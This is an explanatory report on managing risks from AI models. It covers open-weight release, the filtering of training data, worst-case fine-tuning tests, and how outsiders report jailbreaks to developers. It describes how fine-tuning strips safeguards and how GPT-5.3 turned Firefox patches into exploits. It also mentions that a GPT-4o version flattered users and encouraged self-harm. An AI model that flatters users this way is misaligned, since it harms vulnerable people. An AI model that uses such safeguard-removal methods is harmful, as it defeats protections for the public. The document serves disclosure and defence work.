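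The best current guide to T is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

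The gap in hacking ability is slightly longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, attacked three simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out about five months earlier, in June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

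These figures may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Closed models also improve so fast that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

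Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for hacking, and defenders should probably plan for four. A developer can give defenders more time by warning them before it launches the closed model, because the estimates count from launch.

Defenders also have to get their fixes to users before the delay ends. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Someone did much the same by hand with Dirty Frag. A project that writes fixes during the delay but is slow to ship them may show attackers where to look.

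### Forms and licences for downloadable weights

Some developers require people to apply before downloading a model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets, has a built-in system for this. Users log in, share their contact details and accept the publisher's terms, and the publisher can approve them automatically or one at a time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a set of about 24,000 documents on weapons-related biology in an experiment on making models safer, and users can apply for access to those documents through the same system.

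The release terms usually include a licence that forbids certain uses. The publisher can sue a company that breaks the licence, but can't see what people do with the model files on their own computers, and criminals are unlikely to care about the terms.

A single leak can defeat a restriction on who receives a model's weights, even if every other recipient keeps to the terms. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began to copy them. Meta could ask websites to take copies down but could not get the weights back.

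The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 2,000 people receive a model and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. A leak can also cut short a staged release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

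Two technical measures might help. A developer could put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, which would make leakers easier to identify. The developer could also keep a few layers of the model on its own servers and give users the rest. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider both unproven. Marks that are hard to notice tend to be easier to remove, and attackers have been able to reconstruct small missing parts of a model.

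A request form is a poor safeguard for material that must never leak, but it is still useful for material that would do limited harm if it did. It deters casual misuse and gives the publisher a list of people to warn if something goes wrong.

### Restricted access to hosted models

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can suspend it or restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone on the day the government intervened. OpenAI could do neither with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

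Anthropic used this control to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software. The announcement warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*), so Anthropic was treating restricted access as temporary from the start.

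Choosing large organisations makes sense if the aim is to protect as many users as possible within a few months, since a fix by Apple or Google reaches many devices. It works less well for software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme, and the Linux Foundation can pass on help to projects it supports. But a volunteer has to hear about the programme, apply and find time to deal with the results. Someone like Nick Wellnhofer, who stopped accepting embargoes because security reports took too much time, may benefit more from a finished patch than from a tool that finds more flaws.

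OpenAI offers broader access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026 and is open to individuals as well as companies. People who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, and OpenAI checks people more thoroughly before giving them its most permissive models. Independent researchers can therefore get access without an employer, but those who work under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity, at least to OpenAI.

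Identity checks are more useful for a hosted model than for downloadable weights, because the developer of a hosted model can ban a user who starts attacking systems. With LLaMA, Meta could only stop someone from leaking the weights before it sent them the files.

Both programmes are for people who defend software, and neither provides model weights. Researchers often need the weights to study how a model reasons or whether further training can remove its safeguards.

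### Filtering the training data

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first try to make them less dangerous, usually by training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Before 2025, researchers could usually remove even defences designed to survive fine-tuning within a few hundred training steps.

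O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI, tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. The most careful version of their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
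2. A small AI classifier read the rest and removed those that really seemed to concern dangerous biology.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A simpler version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, about 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to choose the questions carefully, because a model could get 46% of the standard multiple-choice set right just by picking the longest answer. On a harder format that prevents such shortcuts, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

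The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the models still had less knowledge of the filtered topics than the unfiltered model. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics.

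The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think the bigger obstacle is finding good text to train on, since the set they used was part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. But another group had already paid for that collection, and an attacker may find a similar one online.

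A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to look up. It also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes, since other studies found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models less likely to produce it.

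The project's filter removes dangerous documents and, in doing so, gathers them in one place. The researchers withheld this collection because it was hazardous, but they published the filtering code. Withholding the collection makes more work for an attacker but doesn't prevent them from recreating it, since someone with a similar public dataset could probably run the code and keep what it removes. The full run took only a day and a half on 80 chips.

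Results from larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as a comparable model without that cut. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the text on a topic is much weaker than removing it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), yet AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5. Kimi might have been more dangerous without the cut. But attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software, so hacking is probably one of the hardest skills to filter out of a model that is meant to be good at programming.

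### Testing for the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, without staging the release. It first tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing but cannot train such a model from scratch.

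Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, using web browsing, specialist datasets and laboratory instructions with errors that another AI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on security competition puzzles.

OpenAI tested whether a retrained version of the model would reach the level its safety policy calls "High", which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained model did worse overall than o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did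 not reach High in either field tested.

The second comparison was with open-weight models that people could already download. The retrained model was usually the best in biology, but not by much. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it beat a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same dangerous training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

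Measuring uplift against what is already available has the same weakness here as in the jailbreak scale. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the last, the total rises by 30 points, though no single release adds much. OpenAI's fixed threshold guards against this, as long as the company doesn't move it. The tests also can't account for better training methods or tools that appear after the release, when the weights will still be circulating.

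This is nevertheless much better evidence than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, which is all that many developers report. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The full procedure is too expensive for a volunteer group. But a group that releases a small model could at least remove its refusals and compare the result with models that are already public.

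### The case for openness

Safety research is the strongest argument for publishing weights. Researchers outside the companies need them to examine a model's inner workings or test how well its safeguards survive retraining. After DeepSeek released R1, independent groups began safety research on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so that others could study how missing knowledge affects a network's internals.

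Open models also help defenders. The Brown students' argument about detection had some merit, because OpenAI found that detectors were more accurate when trained on text from larger models. A maintainer can also run an open model on their own computer to keep an embargoed flaw off an AI company's servers, which would solve one of the problems Stanley described.

Supporters of openness also point out that the predicted disasters have not happened. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some commentators said it would be a disaster if criminals obtained such a model. Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and argued in the autumn of 2026, more than a month after its release, that little had changed. By the end of October, after a run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", he still largely held this view but was nervous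 about it. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, though he thought it suited people who already expected a difficult period. This evidence covers only a few weeks, and it is hard to tell which attackers used an open model.

The harm is already clear in one area, synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them, according to Casper and colleagues. People have also published thousands of language models with their safeguards removed.

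The evidence supports delaying the release of the most capable models better than it supports keeping weights closed permanently. Much alignment research can use a six-month-old model, while an attacker looking for unpatched flaws gains most from the newest one. Volunteer defenders outside the trusted programmes lose most from a delay, because they have to wait as long as the attackers do.

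## Reporting jailbreaks from outside the laboratories

A company that hosts its own model can ban attackers and change the safeguards whenever it likes, provided it knows what is wrong. Outsiders often find jailbreaks before the company does, and many want to report them. Someone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel can read in its public documentation whom to contact and how long the embargo may last. For jailbreaks, companies give different answers to these questions, and sometimes they give none.

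### A jailbreak found by accident

In the summer of 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was a MATS fellow working on systems that monitor AI agents for signs of deception. That September he discovered that a tool he had built to generate data for this work could be turned into a universal jailbreak for several companies' models with small changes. He had been planning to publish the tool's code.

He noticed the problem only because he considered how someone might misuse the tool. Because the research was meant to make AI safer, a reviewer could easily have missed the problem, much as a biosafety professional missed the gene drive project at iGEM. Open alignment researchers often publish their code, so even projects that seem purely defensive are worth checking.

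Barton-Cooper began telling the affected companies that month, through official channels where he could find them and informal contacts elsewhere. In October he wrote to the safety address at xAI, which makes the Grok models and has since become SpaceXAI, and included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that he received only an automated reply.

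Some companies fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models with it. Later Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better, but Barton-Cooper could not confirm that his report was the reason. A researcher who doesn't know whether a company has read a report, let alone acted on it, can't judge when it is safe to publish.

In 2026 he published a general account of the finding, with results for each model he had tested. He withheld the jailbreak and removed the technical passages. Affected companies and AI safety institutes could apply for a fuller version by giving a name, an organisation and an intended use. He reasoned that the public version contained nothing new for attackers, and that people needed to know such jailbreaks still worked. He recognised that results for each model could steer attackers towards the weakest models, a risk Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

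This was a sensible compromise, similar to the one Microsoft reached over its disguised toxins. But Microsoft could pay IBBIS to hold the restricted material and judge applicants, while Barton-Cooper had to set up his own access scheme and decide how much to publish. He made that decision alone, which is when the unilateralist's curse is most harmful.

### Where an outsider can report

Barton-Cooper's co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table combines their account with Anthropic's pages from January to July 2026.

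| Channel | Open to | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement; up to $35,000; publication only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's form for universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone | No stated reward or publication date |
| Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment; publication once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
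| OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, outputs, findings and correspondence |
| Google's feedback button and legal complaint form | Any user | No way to describe the method; no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | Jailbreaks are outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | No specific route | Jailbreaks are outside its vulnerability programme |

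Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's hacking programme is more open than its biology bounty because of outside pressure. The timing fits this explanation, since Anthropic announced the hacking programme in July, just after the government had suspended Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak. Another possible reason is that a leaked biological jailbreak could do harm that no patch could undo, though this would not explain why Anthropic keeps biological jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed.

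Researchers outside the bounty programmes can report biological jailbreaks to Anthropic, but without clear terms for what happens next. By January 2026 anyone could submit a universal one through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy also gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that these researchers have nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak, which is too strong in Anthropic's case.

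According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who worked with Carnegie Mellon's computer emergency response team reported two jailbreaks of Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. The researcher later tried one of them again, found that exactly the same prompts still worked, and says that Anthropic did not reply to messages about it. This is only the researcher's account, but a resolved jailbreak could plausibly work again, because companies keep replacing their models and safeguards, and each replacement can bring back an old weakness.

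Organisations with contacts inside the companies do somewhat better. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would readily try to persuade people towards extremism, and newer models from all three did so much less. FAR.AI's report may have helped, although the companies could already have been working on this. Gleave still finds that companies dispute how serious a reported problem is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

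Money is a smaller obstacle than the terms. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). It is unclear whether jailbreaks qualify.

### What a finder has to accept

Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks a developer's terms of use, because it requires asking the model for harmful output. Researchers have therefore asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to restrict the accounts of good-faith researchers who follow stated rules, or to take legal action against them.

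Anthropic's security bounty policy includes a safe harbour, but this protection may not cover jailbreaks. It applies to people who look for vulnerabilities in line with the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, even though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. It promises only not to take legal action, so a researcher could still lose their account, which seems the more likely penalty.

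Companies can struggle to tell researchers from attackers, because an attacker who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Anthropic's security bounty partly addresses this by requiring testers to label their requests with their username on HackerOne, the platform that runs the bounty, so the company can recognise them before anything goes wrong. A similar label for jailbreak testing would let researchers identify themselves in advance. Attackers would gain little from a false label if the company watched labelled accounts and could still close them for abuse.

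People who join the biology bounty get clearer permission. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives them free access to a model with the company's current safeguards and authorises them to attack it. They try to get the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and sets the reward at its sole discretion.

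In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are taking part, but they may not reveal a jailbreak, even a fixed one, or describe the safeguards, questions or models without permission. OpenAI's agreement is similarly broad.

Neither agreement clearly allows a finder to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Under Anthropic's other terms, participants in its hacking programme may tell other affected companies, and Anthropic asks finders in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to report separately to each AI organisation concerned. So whether someone may warn Google about a jailbreak they found in Claude can depend on which of Anthropic's channels they used. A finder who wants to warn every affected developer should probably do so before signing any agreement.

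Publication is also largely up to the company. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, which has no deadline. Yet when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or in some cases once there is a patch. A similar limit for reports about its own software would be fairer.

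Its safe harbour also requires that reports be "unconditional". The rule is meant to stop extortion, but a finder who announces a 90-day deadline, as is common with software flaws, might reasonably wonder whether that counts as a condition.

### The developers' reasons

Developers have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret. Anyone with an account can try it, often without any technical skill, and some of those people are dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. Keeping the test questions secret is also reasonable, since a list of questions a company considers especially dangerous is a guide to what to ask.

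Google keeps jailbreaks out of its bug reporting programme because it thinks they need long-term work. However, it sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Reports about harmful content go elsewhere.

Google is probably right that a company can't fix jailbreaks one at a time, but it would still benefit from receiving reports of them. Researchers working on a long-term solution need examples of jailbreaks that work. The thumbs-down button is a poor way to collect them because users can flag a bad answer but can't explain how they obtained it.

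Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore jailbreak reports to limit their legal liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could help someone sue it for negligence. A company that never acknowledges a jailbreak report likewise leaves less of a record to explain. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. This makes the motive plausible, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report for this reason, since a company with too few staff to handle reports might also fail to reply.

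The non-disclosure agreements are harder to defend once a company has fixed the jailbreak. Keeping the prompt secret still protects the public, but hiding the fact that the jailbreak existed, or that the fix took five months, mostly protects the company's reputation. The agreements also drive away some of the people companies most want to hear from. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News complained that participants who had signed would have no recourse if the company rejected their report. One commenter who was interested in the work thought signing was "a lot to ask".

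### Where the comparison with software fails

The argument for a disclosure deadline in software assumes that the company can fix the flaw if it tries. Jailbreak fixes are often partial. Suppose that a company's new filter blocks 90% of the variations on a reported jailbreak. An attacker who tries 20 independent variations has an 88% chance of finding one that works:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Real variations resemble one another, so the true chance may be lower. A company can also close an attacker's account after the first few attempts. But a published jailbreak gives attackers a much better starting point, even after the original prompt stops working. This is the strongest argument for keeping some prompts secret indefinitely.

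When a jailbreak has no known fix, the public's main protection for months may be that the finder keeps it secret. A finder who sets a deadline for publishing it would then be putting the public at risk to punish a company for not fixing a problem it may not know how to fix.

Publishing a jailbreak also does less to protect the people at risk than publishing a software flaw. A Linux administrator who reads about an unpatched flaw can disable the affected module. The likely victims of a jailbreak are people other than the model's users, such as those an attacker might target with the model's help, and they can't install anything to protect themselves. The main benefits of publishing are pressure on the company and help for other researchers, and a general account that leaves out the prompt can provide much of both.

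The same jailbreak may also work on many companies' models. Suppose it affects six companies, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all six fix it in time is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Publishing on day 90 would therefore usually expose at least one model that is still vulnerable, but waiting for the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely. linux-distros has a similar problem, but its members can usually use the same patch, whereas AI companies have different safeguards and may each need to develop their own fix.

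Reporting a jailbreak in an open-weight model can improve the next version, and companies that host the model can add filters, but the jailbreak will keep working on downloaded copies. This matters less for skilled attackers, who can already remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, than for people who can paste a prompt but not train a model. If a jailbreak works on both hosted and open models, fixing the hosted ones doesn't make the prompt safe to publish.

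Hosted models have two advantages over ordinary software. A company can apply a fix for all its users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. It also doesn't have to publish the fix, so attackers can't work backwards from it to the flaw, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. A company that has a good fix can therefore lift an embargo quickly, though the finder may still need to retest the fix after later updates.

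### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately, most importantly to narrow their non-disclosure agreements. People who find jailbreaks would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This accounts for how jailbreaks differ from software flaws, because the deadline would apply to the general description and the prompt could stay secret for as long as it is dangerous.

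They also want each developer to publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to check a grade. Anthropic has published draft rules for hacking jailbreaks, but as of May 2026 it still used an internal rubric for biological ones.

Another proposal is to keep reporting channels open all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of running one- or two-month competitions on a narrow topic. Anthropic's current bounty covers only biology, but it already accepts applications on a rolling basis, and participants can report at any time. An earlier Anthropic bounty, announced in August 2024, required people to apply for an invitation by a fixed date.

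In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks for the whole industry. It would work roughly like this:

1. A finder sends it one report.
2. Its staff grade the report against a standard that all the leading developers helped to write, with outside specialists checking whether the model's output is really dangerous.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
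4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish, pays a reward from a fund that the developers contribute to, and adds the case to public statistics.

CERT/CC has coordinated responses to software flaws in much this way since 1988, and it has handled at least one jailbreak case. In April 2025 it published a note on jailbreaks that worked on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It rated them as low in severity on their own, and reported that various affected companies had given statements and changed their services to block them. One coordinator can therefore get rival companies to respond to the same jailbreak, but a jailbreak that helped with a biological weapon would be much harder to coordinate than these low-severity ones.

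The public statistics may be the most useful part of the plan. They would show how many jailbreaks each company received, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. A company that took 200 days when its competitors took 20 would have to explain the delay, without anyone needing to publish a prompt to apply this pressure. Openwall's published embargo dates do something similar for Linux. The figures would need careful reading, since a company that encourages reports will receive more of them.

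Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak and hold them to a non-disclosure agreement. These requirements seem like a mistake for a first report. The clearinghouse could accept reports from strangers, as linux-distros does, and ask for a name only before it pays a reward or shares other people's findings.

The people who receive reports are the greater risk. A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. It would also have to decide which governments to tell. After the Fable 5 suspension, a company might fear that a routine report could lead to its model being taken offline within a day. Agreed severity levels would help, especially if the clearinghouse immediately sent governments only the most serious cases and included the rest in the statistics.

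The clearinghouse also couldn't force anyone to cooperate. Leading developers have already agreed to share information about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much those developers use the agreement. A developer that ignores reports sent to its own safety inbox may also ignore reports from a clearinghouse, although its competitors would see it doing so.

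### FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can write a report about a flaw in an AI system and prepare it for several recipients at once. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

They identified five problems with existing systems:

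- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- **Knowing what counts.** Some systems take only security flaws and others only incidents that have already caused harm. They also classify harms in incompatible ways.
- **Giving the right details.** The longest form had 53 fields and one of OpenAI's had seven. Most asked for the name of the model but not for its version or whether the finder had used a website or another product, which developers need to know to reproduce a flaw.
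- **Telling everyone affected.** Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw probably affects them too.
- **Handling illegal material.** In cases that involve images of child sexual abuse, possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime, but few systems warn people about this.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The nine that allowed disclosure include Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for ordinary security flaws, so the figure doesn't mean that participants in their jailbreak bounties may publish their findings.

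The forms also take time. A finder who reported to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme and CERT/CC would have to fill in about 30 fields, many of them with the same information. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions they see next. If they answer yes to the third, the site directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Once the user has answered the questions, the site produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients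 based on the models and problems in the report. The user chooses which of them to send it to, or just downloads the file. By default the site keeps no copy and does not ask who the user is.

If the user sends the report to CERT/CC, it enters VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating responses to software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note about it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The user no longer has to work out which companies share the weakness, which Barton-Cooper had to do himself.

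At its launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave the user a list of suitable recipients and a file to send. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found, and used the results to improve the form. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it can't make developers respond.

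Sending one report to many places at once is risky for jailbreaks in particular, because some of the suggested recipients are public databases of AI incidents, which exist to make problems widely known. Immediate reporting to these databases makes sense for a biased chatbot, but someone with a working universal jailbreak should leave them out until the developers have responded. The prompt itself should stay out of the report until a recipient offers a secure way to send it.

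FLARE-AI grew out of several years of work on protecting outside researchers. Its creators first argued that companies should offer a legal safe harbour for good-faith research on AI and accept reports about safety problems as well as security flaws. They tested their ideas with hundreds of volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON. A 2024 workshop led to a 2025 proposal for third-party flaw disclosure, which called for standard reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared systems for passing reports on. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and the beginnings of a shared system. Only the companies can offer the safe harbour, which Longpre and colleagues still consider essential. An anonymous form makes reporting safer, but the finder has usually tested the jailbreak from an account that the company can trace and close.

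## Capability insights from alignment research

A capability insight is an idea that helps people build stronger AI. When someone finds one, there is no flaw to fix and nobody to warn, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak can warn the developer, who can change the model. The people best placed to judge how dangerous a capability insight is mostly work for AI companies, and they are also the most likely to use it.

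The harm is also hard to establish. The 2023 review *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes how an advance can attract investment, bring more companies close to the lead and push all of them to spend less time on safety. Nobody can check afterwards whether a particular paper brought dangerous AI forward by a week. Some people don't regard faster progress as a harm, because it would also bring the benefits of AI sooner.

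Alignment researchers come across capability insights because making a model do what people want often requires the same knowledge as making it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example. Research organisations have responded with very different publication policies.

### MIRI's secrecy by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results internal. Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) gives the reasons.

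MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment, and Soares compared what might come of this work to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes results more trustworthy but never makes a computer faster. If alignment theory turned out like this, he thought MIRI should publish it widely. Probability theory was central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. An alignment insight of that kind might speed up AI in ways that nobody could foresee for five or ten years. Soares thought it very hard to tell the two kinds apart in advance, so he favoured long delays.

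He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might advance capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, and the longer it kept a result private, the more likely it was that someone else would waste time rediscovering it.

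By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the research push behind the policy had "largely failed". MIRI repeated this judgement in January 2024, when it made policy and public communication its main priorities. Later that year it closed its Agent Foundations research team.

Secrecy also hampered later work at MIRI. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) describes the year he spent, from September 2022, on a small team that Soares mentored. The team could share its own ideas but needed Soares's permission to pass on his. Since the project's whole purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, the members often couldn't tell which ideas were his. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about where it came from, so they shared little. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because he considered it close to capability insights.

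Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who in 2019 had helped persuade Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa also blames the team's inexperience and its trouble communicating with Soares. A colleague disputed the tone of his account.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski, another former MIRI researcher, also says that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks feedback, although he still favours secrecy for dangerous capabilities work. These accounts are fairly good evidence of the policy's drawbacks, but there is almost no evidence of its benefits, because outsiders can't judge whether results they have never seen would have sped up AI.

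### Conjecture's three labels

Leahy later co-founded two organisations with nearly opposite policies. EleutherAI publishes its models, while Conjecture, an AI company, began with strict rules on secrecy. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that might speed up the development of very capable AI, and it requires a label for every project.

| Label | Who may know | How staff can loosen it |
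|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list, who may include outsiders | To private, if every project member and the infohazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation | To public, if every project member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable; Conjecture treats publication as permanent |

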